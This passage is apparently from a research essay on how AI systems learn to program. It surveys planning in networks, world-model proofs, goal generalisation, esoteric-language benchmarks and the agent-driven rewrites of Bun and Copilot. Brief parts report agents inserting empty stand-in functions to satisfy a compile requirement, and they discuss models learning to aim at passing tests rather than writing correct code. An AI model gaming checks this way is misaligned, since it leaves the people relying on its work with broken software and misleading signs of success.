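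Many researchers combine the two. The MAP-Elites method divides possible solutions into types and keeps the best of each, so a mediocre program can survive if it is the best of its type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* lists MAP-Elites among the techniques AlphaEvolve can use.

Lehman and Stanley's argument counts against the view that a single reward for the finished program is enough, and the results from the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU support it. It counts less against reinforcement in general, because novelty can itself be rewarded, as it was for Pryor's dolphins. It applies only partly to the goal view, because a planner that looks far enough ahead can work out why it should drive away from the exit.

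### How large the programs have been

| Learner | Size of its programs | What helped it find them |
|---|---|---|
| Avida populations | 17–43 instructions needed for EQU | Rewards for simpler functions |
| Abolafia and colleagues' network | Up to about 30 characters | Reward for nearly correct output |
| AlphaDev | Up to 63 instructions | Searching ahead |
| DreamCoder | 5 calls for sorting, equivalent to 32 basic ones | A growing library and a range of tasks |
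| *Write, Execute, Assess* | Up to 29 lines, or 158 tokens | Random programs to imitate, and checks on unfinished code |
| Cowsik and colleagues' writer | Fewer than 20 commands in the published examples | A partner that learns from its programs |

The program lengths are in different units, and one line of Python can do the work of many assembly instructions. Even so, all of these programs would fit on a page or two, whereas pretrained models now write and repair large software projects. The two longest of these programs came from systems that evaluate unfinished programs and explore several ways to continue them.

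We can't conclude from this gap that reward from scratch has a low ceiling, because most of the learners were tiny. Abolafia and colleagues' network had 70 units in its two main layers, and AlphaDev trained for at most two days on each task. None of them used nearly as much computation as pretraining a large language model takes. DreamCoder's results suggest that a learner could build much longer programs if each success gave it larger parts to work with. But it would also need a long series of tasks in which to find those parts, and so far people have had to supply most of the tasks.

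## Do trained networks plan towards goals?

AlphaDev planned its programs because its engineers had built a search into it. But a network without a built-in search might still learn to plan, because planning earns more reward. The reinforcement view and the goal view could then both be right about the same network, since it would have learned through reward to write programs by planning.

A simple game shows how reward could produce an inner procedure of this kind. A learner repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, and occasionally the levers swap. A network without memory can only learn to prefer one lever, so after a swap it keeps choosing the wrong one until further training changes its weights. After training on many such games, a network that can take its recent choices and payouts into account switches levers after a few failures,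 even though its weights no longer change. A statistician would advise much the same. If a swap comes about once in 50 choices, the odds that one has just happened are 1 to 49. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap, so three in a row raise the odds to 64 to 49 in favour of a swap.

The policy-gradient rule contains no model of the levers, but the network that gets the most reward under it keeps track of which lever is good. Turner's account of reinforced computations suggests that planning could arise in the same way. It is hard to tell a network that plans from one that only behaves as if it does.

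### The lookup table

In comments on the 2020 work by Ngo, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a mesa-optimiser as any trained model that runs an internal search. Adam Gleave, another researcher, objected that this definition depends on a system's internal workings rather than its behaviour. In principle, a lookup table listing a searching system's response to every possible situation would behave identically without searching. Gleave preferred to ask whether a learner keeps pursuing its goal in an environment it has never seen.

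Ngo answered that lookup tables give people faulty intuitions because they are so extreme. A table with a row for every possible task description of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would need 10^500 rows. Jaan Tallinn, another participant, added that somebody would have to run the original search to fill in the table. Ngo also argued that a behavioural test doesn't avoid questions about causes. A learner may fail in a new environment because it lacks the ability or because the environment is a bad test. If it succeeds, it may have the goal, or it may have worked out that acting as if it did is the only way to survive.

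Gleave agreed that tables are an extreme case but thought the problem was real, because a large collection of heuristics could also look like search. Such a collection is the serious alternative to planning as an explanation of how models program. A model trained on millions of programs may have a rule of thumb for nearly every function it is asked to write, and its finished programs would look like a planner's.

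### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers can learn more by looking inside the network. Its activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a probe, usually a linear classifier, can learn to predict from those numbers what the network will do several steps later. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far ahead, although the task requires no planning. Researchers therefore also change the numbers to represent a different future step and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

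In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, only a memory laid out like the board and three rounds of computation before each move.

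Bush and colleagues say a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

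The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels in which the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. To the numbers for squares on the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never". To the numbers for the first square of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction leading along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes:

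| Layer changed | Agent takes the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Box goes the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure comes from 200 levels of that type, repeated with five separately trained or random probes. The random patterns varied widely in their effect, so the clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's pattern worked 20 times as often as the random ones. The agent evidently uses these representations to decide where to go many moves later.

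The agent also appeared to search. Its arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, along several routes at once, and when a promising route turned out to be blocked, the arrows switched to another. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate. Among copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read best also benefited most from extra time to think, so the plans and the ability to use that time developed together.

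This is strong evidence that reinforcement from scratch can produce a planner. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest part, because it rests on examples of the agent revising its routes rather than a measurement of how it compares them. The network's design probably also helped, since a memory shaped like the board can easily represent a route. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a differently built network and in a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A programmer also has far more possible actions than the four in Sokoban, and can't see the finished program in advance the way a Sokoban player can see the targets.

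### Looking ahead in chess

Earlier evidence came from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally searches through future positions, but the researchers removed the search and let the network choose a move directly. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

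Researchers ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied its activity on one square from the altered run into the original. If that square mattered, the network should become less likely to find the right move. The important square was often the one where the winning side would land on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. Replacing the activity on that square in one middle layer cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding any square altered in the position and the first move's destination, the most important cut the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. A probe could predict the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

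This showed that a network could learn to look ahead, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement than the Sokoban study. The chess network had learned to imitate the results of an earlier engine's search, so planning had already shaped all its training examples. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compared several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network does consider several lines, up to seven moves ahead, and that how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

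Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final layer chose something else. Most of these wins required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

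Someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the network had failed to look ahead. This supports Ngo's point about the causes of failure. A code-writing model could likewise work out an unusual solution and then write a more conventional one that doesn't work, though tests on chess puzzles haven't shown this.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

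When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with that word, usually after rewording the line to fit. The same kind of change elsewhere in the original couplet had no such effect on the last word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

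Smaller models can rhyme without planning the rhyme in advance. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It replied with a good rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word. Nobody could have told from the poems alone that the first model had planned its rhyme while Gemma had improvised.

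Hanna and Ameisen separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent "accountant". Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a" in such tests, while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

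The couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't help the models reach it. With the new sound still in place, they found a matching rhyme as easily from their original line as from the changed one. The models planned forwards but hardly at all backwards, as a programmer does when choosing a data structure that will make a later step possible.

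### Planning while writing code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They counted the model as planning on a task if it had a feature for a later token and suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed some of the code in between and removed the later token altogether. By this standard, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The other 36 got neither label, often because the later token already appeared in the task description or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

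In one task, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model's solution began by sorting the digits. A feature for "sort" was active at the first indentation, before the model had written any code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began by defining a variable called `max_num`, never sorted anything, and failed the tests.

Other examples are less convincing. The program for one task used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced its "2" to a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The network has done very little computation by that layer, so this may be an association between words rather than a plan based on the task. The researchers' definition of planning also concerns a single later token and, unlike Bush and colleagues' definition, doesn't require the model to predict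 what the code will do.

The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only seven of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. The researchers had chosen tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could not do better, but the difference between the two groups is still informative. The base model did plan, sometimes badly. On the digits task it planned towards "max" and never sorted. On the task with the formula it had two competing plans, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined planning that was already there. That favours the inheritance view, though the evidence comes from very short programs and one small model.

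Work from 2026 finds plenty of information about future code inside models, but much of the evidence comes from probes. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that models trained as coding agents represent programs in a way that linear probes can read. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Jin and Rinard, who trained a network on programs for a simple grid world and could read both the current and future states of a running program from the network's activity. Predicting what a program will do is part of planning one. But the paper also cites a 2022 study by Troshin and Chirkova, who found that code models represented syntax well but captured little about deeper properties, such as whether two programs compute the same thing.

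According to *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe can predict whether a model's program will be correct before the model writes its first token, even after controlling for the length of the task description. The model may have already settled on a solution, but the probe could also be detecting which tasks are difficult. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tests separately whether researchers can read correctness from a model's activity and whether they can improve the code by changing that activity. It cites a study in which Roy and colleagues could detect signs of hallucination but couldn't correct it by steering the model in the direction they had found.

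Other results suggest that language models seldom plan far ahead within their hidden activity. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples, and their activity predicted tokens much less well the further ahead those tokens were. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) searched networks for places where information about a planned word collects and takes effect. It found them only in models of particular sizes and designs, although information about future words was more widespread. Today's strongest coding models are far larger than any of these, and they can write out a plan before they start, which leaves less need to hold the whole plan in hidden activity.

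Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement might produce more planning than pretraining does. When a model in pretraining wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from its mistakes. If it writes code that stores a customer's orders in a form that can't be sorted later, the whole program may fail. Comparing a coding model's hidden plans before and after reinforcement on programming tasks would test this idea directly.

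### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach many different goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and has at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another must never change. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

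Anyone who can observe the agent's choices under different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by up to 24 percentage points with goals of 11 steps, about 7.5 points with 101 steps, and about 2.4 points with 1,001 steps.

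The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an agent must press it 100 times. The agent can choose the goal that the door opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. When r is 20, a good agent chooses "more than 20", and when r is 90, it chooses "at most 90". A perfect agent switches when r is about 70, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. Repeating this for every action and state gives a complete model of the environment.

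The result applies only to agents whose goals take more than one step. An agent that cares only about the immediate effect of its next action has to know which action is best, but not by how much. It would make the same choice between chances of 60% and 30% as between 90% and 10%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover a useful model from such an agent. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

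This theorem makes it less plausible that a network could learn to program purely by collecting unrelated tricks. A learner that could reliably meet a wide range of long specifications would have to encode a good deal about what code does when it runs. But the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in programming, because a computer has an astronomical number of states and no programmer reliably achieves every goal of a given length. The bound also allows large relative errors for rare events. At 101 steps and δ of 0.1, the estimated probability of an event that happens 1% of the time could be zero, and many serious bugs appear less often than that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

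Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The theorem concerns only the agent's policy, so Gleave's giant lookup table would satisfy it as well as a planner would. The table would contain all the information needed to simulate the environment without simulating it. Researchers still need experiments like the one on Sokoban to find out how an agent chooses its actions.

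### Which goals reinforcement instils

A planner also needs a goal, and training may instil a different goal from the one the trainer intended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this depends on the order of training. They trained 108 agents, each with its own training sequence, to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the shape and a small penalty for every other step. Some agents learned one goal, while others learned one and then trained on another.

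The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. The agents' preferences between these objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.7% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

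An agent first trained to seek one kind of object still favoured that object's colour or shape after three million steps of training on another, even if the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent that moved from red crosses to black crosses would tend to value crosses more and learn relatively little about black. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore produce quite different preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

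Consistent preferences don't show that these agents planned. A network that heads for anything cross-shaped would also choose consistently. Tallinn made a similar point in the discussion with Gleave, using two agents that learn to leave mazes. One might learn to seek exits and the other exit signs, and neither would have to search ahead. Both would score perfectly in training if every exit had a sign.

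Similarly, rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to aim for correct programs or only for passing the tests. If Brown and Young's result carries over, a model that first learned to satisfy tests might keep that aim after later training rewarded correct programs, because the two goals have so much in common. Their agents were small networks in toy mazes, and the effect remains to be tested in coding models.

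## Can models program from a description alone?

A learner that works from goals should be able to act on a description even if it has never seen anything similar or been rewarded for it. Ngo's distinction between agents trained on each task and agents that generalise to new ones depends on the same ability. Researchers have tested language models on invented procedures and on familiar problems in rarely used programming languages.

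### Code that the model never saw run

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, put the description in the training data instead of the prompt. They generated short Python functions with made-up names, such as Blaankle, which doubles a number and returns the absolute value of the result. A model first learned to predict the function's code. It then got a word problem about Blaankle with an input such as −3, and had to answer 6 without seeing the code again.

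The researchers trained the model on the code of 200 functions and included 30 worked examples for each of the first hundred. The main measure was the model's accuracy on the second hundred, for which it saw only the code. In the "proactive" order of training, the model learned from the code and examples of the first hundred functions before reading the code of the second hundred. In the "retroactive" order, it read the code of all 200 and then practised running the first hundred.

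With the proactive order, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 37% of problems about the second hundred functions. It had answered none before training, and either stage alone achieved little or nothing. So the model had to learn from other functions how code relates to behaviour before it could learn much from reading the code of these.

Models did better when the code was in the prompt than when they had to recall it. Recall gives a model more chances to go wrong. If it recalls and carries out each of five steps correctly 82% of the time, it will get the right answer 37% of the time. Writing out the intermediate steps helped, although larger models could sometimes answer without them.

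The training method mattered most in the retroactive order. Reinforcement on the first hundred functions improved accuracy on the second hundred faster than imitation did, because imitation at first led the model to memorise the examples. In a test on a Llama model, a third method, which learns from a fixed set of good and bad answers, did better than imitation but worse than reinforcement. Learning from failures therefore probably explains part of reinforcement's advantage, as it may in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with nested functions.

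Cook and colleagues also found that models could learn a function about as well from one piece of code as from 100 worked examples. But both methods benefited from the 3,000 worked examples of other functions in the first stage.

The test with invented ciphers gives better evidence that a model can follow a description. When GPT-4o learned the ciphers from examples that mostly used a few common shifts, such as moving each letter 13 places, it did worse on other shifts, but its accuracy depended much less on the shift when it learned from the code. A model that only recalled similar cases should have had the same weakness either way.

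These results show that a model can carry out a procedure that nobody has demonstrated to it. They are weaker evidence that a model can program, because the code lists every step, whereas a programmer has to work out the steps. All the invented functions also used the same few loops, conditions and arithmetic operations, so the model had practised every part of them.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

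It is harder to write a program from a goal and the rules of a new language. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tried this with two languages. One was Brainfuck, the eight-command language in which Abolafia and colleagues' network wrote its programs. The other was Befunge, whose programs are grids of symbols that can run in any direction. Every prompt contained the language's full rules and some explained examples. Here are the results for two OpenAI models, with ten examples for the printing tasks:

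| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |

Both models could easily have solved these problems in Python. Han and colleagues blame pretraining. They argue that a model can often predict the next token from surface patterns, so its reasoning becomes tied to the forms in which that reasoning usually appears. For example, many models still count positions from zero when asked for Python code that counts from one.

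They also think that reinforcement after pretraining can't easily undo this, because the model explores too close to what it already does. They propose training for reasoning by reward from the start, and compare this to AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier system that had first imitated people. In their own experiment on a small Go board, starting with imitation of expert games restricted what an agent later discovered through reward.

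Han and colleagues accept that a learner starting from scratch could not explore natural language, with its roughly 40,000 tokens. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use a tiny vocabulary and gradually making the tasks harder. They also propose storing knowledge in a separate memory and limiting the reasoning network to a few tokens at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

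The analogy with Go is weak because even random play in Go earns some reward. The o1 results also support both sides. Extensive reinforcement probably helped o1, but it had been pretrained by prediction like the other models, so pretraining can't have trapped it completely.

Newer evidence counts against the claim that prediction ties reasoning to one form. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, let models read a description of a programming task, then blocked access to it before the models wrote any code. The strongest models could often still write the program, so they had stored what they needed elsewhere in their activity.

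The researchers then edited that stored activity. For instance, to make the model multiply a number's digits when asked to add them, one can measure how its activity differs between the two tasks in several programming languages, then add that difference when the model is about to write in another. Such edits usually worked, though the researchers tried only four tasks. Even when a prompt mentioned neither a function nor a language, they could apply one edit for each, and the model would write that function in that language. Training on invented functions in Python alone also carried over to other languages.

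These models therefore represent what a program computes separately from the language it is written in. But they had already learned all the languages and had been trained further after pretraining. Christensen and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data by prediction alone. A network that could attend to only eight tokens at a time passed 99% of the tests that combined two edits, while one with unrestricted attention predicted equally well but passed only 9%. This gives some support to Han and colleagues' idea of a narrow view, although the network with unrestricted attention may have stored the information somewhere the researchers did not edit.

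### What stronger models do with the same languages

Models' results in unfamiliar programming languages now differ greatly depending on whether they can use tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the obscure languages, even with the language's documentation and up to five rounds of feedback. Three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs often ran but did the wrong thing. In the three rarest languages, at least 70% of its attempts failed before they could run.

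*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of these languages. The agents could run code as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit three answers to each. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average. In Brainfuck it solved 79 of 80, compared with two when it had to write a program straight from the description.

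The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves, although nobody had suggested this. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program 13 times as long. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27.

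This resembles means-ends analysis. The agent can't reliably write the code it needs, so it first writes a program to generate it. But programmers have long written code that generates other code, and some have published Brainfuck generators, so the agents may have remembered the strategy. The dependence on a familiar language also fits Han and colleagues' diagnosis, since the agents could apply much of their skill to Brainfuck only through Python, JavaScript or Rust.

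The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. They gave them either written advice based mainly on Opus's work, or a small library of working code for building generators, without solutions to any of the problems:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
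| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Describing the strategy hardly helped the agents, because they couldn't build the parts it called for. Once they had the parts, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could combine them, but Haiku still could not. Besides a goal and a good plan, an agent needs to know how to perform each operation, which Newell and Simon's method presupposes. Reward can sometimes supply what is missing, as it did for the small model in the factory-puzzle experiment.

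Models have improved since these tests. The score in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026) is an average over 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. According to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, the task is to build SQLite, a widely used database engine, from scratch. This is far more demanding than a set of 80 short exercises, but it is a poor test of acting without precedent, because models have seen plenty of COBOL and SQLite's source code is public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. That is better evidence that the model can cope with something new, but it isn't evidence that it can program.

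### Are goals made of learned parts?

The goal view starts from a goal, which must itself come from somewhere. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. They collected 98 games, such as throwing balls into a bin, and translated each one by hand into a program that scores a record of a player's actions.

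The games had many parts in common. Ignoring which objects were involved, the researchers counted 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. The researchers then built a system that recombines pieces of these programs and keeps the results that most resemble human games. People judged its games as good as human ones when they were of the same general type as a game a person had invented. The more unusual games got lower ratings on average. Some combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

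If people assemble goals from parts they have already learned, an abstract goal is closer to a learned behaviour than people on either side of the dispute assume. A learner could compose a new goal much as it composes a new program. Programmers do something like this when they write a test before the code, because a test is a program that scores behaviour. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* also composes tasks.

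But a learner can know what a goal consists of without knowing how to reach it. Anyone who can multiply can check that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but finding those two numbers from their product also requires a method of searching. Composing goals from parts therefore explains how a learner could want something new, but not how it works out what to do. The goal view and the reinforcement view disagree about how it does that.

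The evidence for composition has limits too. Davidson and colleagues translated the games into a language they had designed, and anyone using a small language has to repeat structures. Their system also learned from human games which combinations looked right. Some of the games it produced were incoherent, which suggests that creating a good goal takes some judgement of the whole. The experiment doesn't show how people acquire that judgement.

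### Telling a followed description from a recalled solution

A test can show whether a model is following a description or recalling a similar solution only if the two would lead to different answers. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models the formal rules of a small language and asked whether a program would run or break a rule. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "/" meant multiply and "\*" meant divide. Under those rules, "5 / 0" is valid and "5 \* 0" is an error, the reverse of the usual result.

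Open models did especially badly on this version. They also did badly when new symbols replaced the familiar ones, so conflict with what they had already learned wasn't the only problem. Marinov and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on what they learned in pretraining than on the rules they are given. The study did not test the strongest closed models, which may do much better.

Cook and colleagues' invented functions and ciphers also distinguish deriving a program from remembering one. The models followed these descriptions, though unreliably. Success in an obscure language doesn't make this distinction, because a model may know the language, remember a solution from a common language, or remember how to translate between the two languages. Christensen and colleagues' edits show that a model can reuse a function across languages, but not whether it derived or remembered the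 function.

Models may also have trained on rare languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses the young languages Gleam and MoonBit, but its researchers could not verify that the models had never trained on them. A single test can also be misleading. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid program in FORM, a language for algebra, for a set of 100 tasks without documentation, but one from the same family of large models completed 46.9% of a different set.

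The tests that separate following from recall are limited because the model is either given the steps or only has to judge a finished program. In a fuller test of the goal view, a strong model would write a program in Marinov and colleagues' altered language, for a specification with no published solution. If the model wrote from habit, its program would multiply where it should divide, and running it would reveal the mistake.

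## Does the skill reach design work that no test scores?

Running a program will reveal that it multiplies where it should divide, but many software design decisions can't be checked this way. Engineers building a hospital appointment system have to work out what the staff need, how to divide the system into parts, and which parts someone will want to change in five years. A poor design can pass every test when the system is built and cost the hospital a lot of money later.

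Reinforcement needs a score, and some design work has no test to provide one. If rewards for passing tests teach a model only how to pass tests, the model should do much worse at this design work. The drop should be smaller if reward teaches something more general, or if the model learned design skill from human code before it received any reward.

### Rewriting a program that already works

In 2026 AI agents rewrote two very large programs, and in both cases they had a working original to copy. One was Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript, which had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working at once at the peak. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, so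 his account isn't neutral, but he is unusually frank about what went wrong.

The old program served as the specification, so an agent that was unsure what a function should do could read the Zig version. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check the new version. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every test on every platform, with none deleted or skipped.

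The people and the agents settled different kinds of question:

| Question | Who settled it | What could reject a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rewrite Bun, and in which language | Sumner | Nothing automatic |
| All at once or in stages | Sumner | Nothing automatic |
| How to translate common patterns | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion | Reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading |
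| How long to keep each piece of data in memory | Agents | Reviewing agents, then the Rust compiler |
| Where to move code whose parts depended on each other in a circle | Agents | The compiler |
| The text of each function | Agents | Reviewing agents, the compiler and the tests |

The agents did make some design decisions, but mostly where a tool would reject a bad one. Even that check was partial, because a compiler can confirm that no circular dependencies remain but not that the new division of the code is sensible.

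Sumner planned for maintainability by having the agents keep the old architecture and translate so closely that engineers who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. The team's understanding of the old program, which Naur would call its theory, therefore still applied. A harder test would be to have agents write a program from scratch and see whether a new team could extend it.

The agents sometimes followed an instruction literally but defeated its purpose. When Sumner wanted every part to compile, they put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

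Other mistakes got past the tests. Sumner lists 19 regressions, all since fixed. One cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The translated code used 64, which a comment marked as temporary, where the original would have used 2,048. None of the million or so checks covered this case. A programmer who had thought about what the limit was for might well have noticed the mistake.

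The other program was the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. GitHub moved it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of tokens, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but people also reviewed the changes.

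GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had rejected that approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to join the old program to the new one, and such code tends to stay. Both approaches worked, and neither team could have used a test to choose between them beforehand.

These projects are strong evidence that agents can write very long, exact programs, but they provide very little evidence about whether agents could have designed Bun or Copilot. People copy too, and Bun itself began in 2021 as a line-for-line translation of part of another tool.

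### Tasks with and without a score

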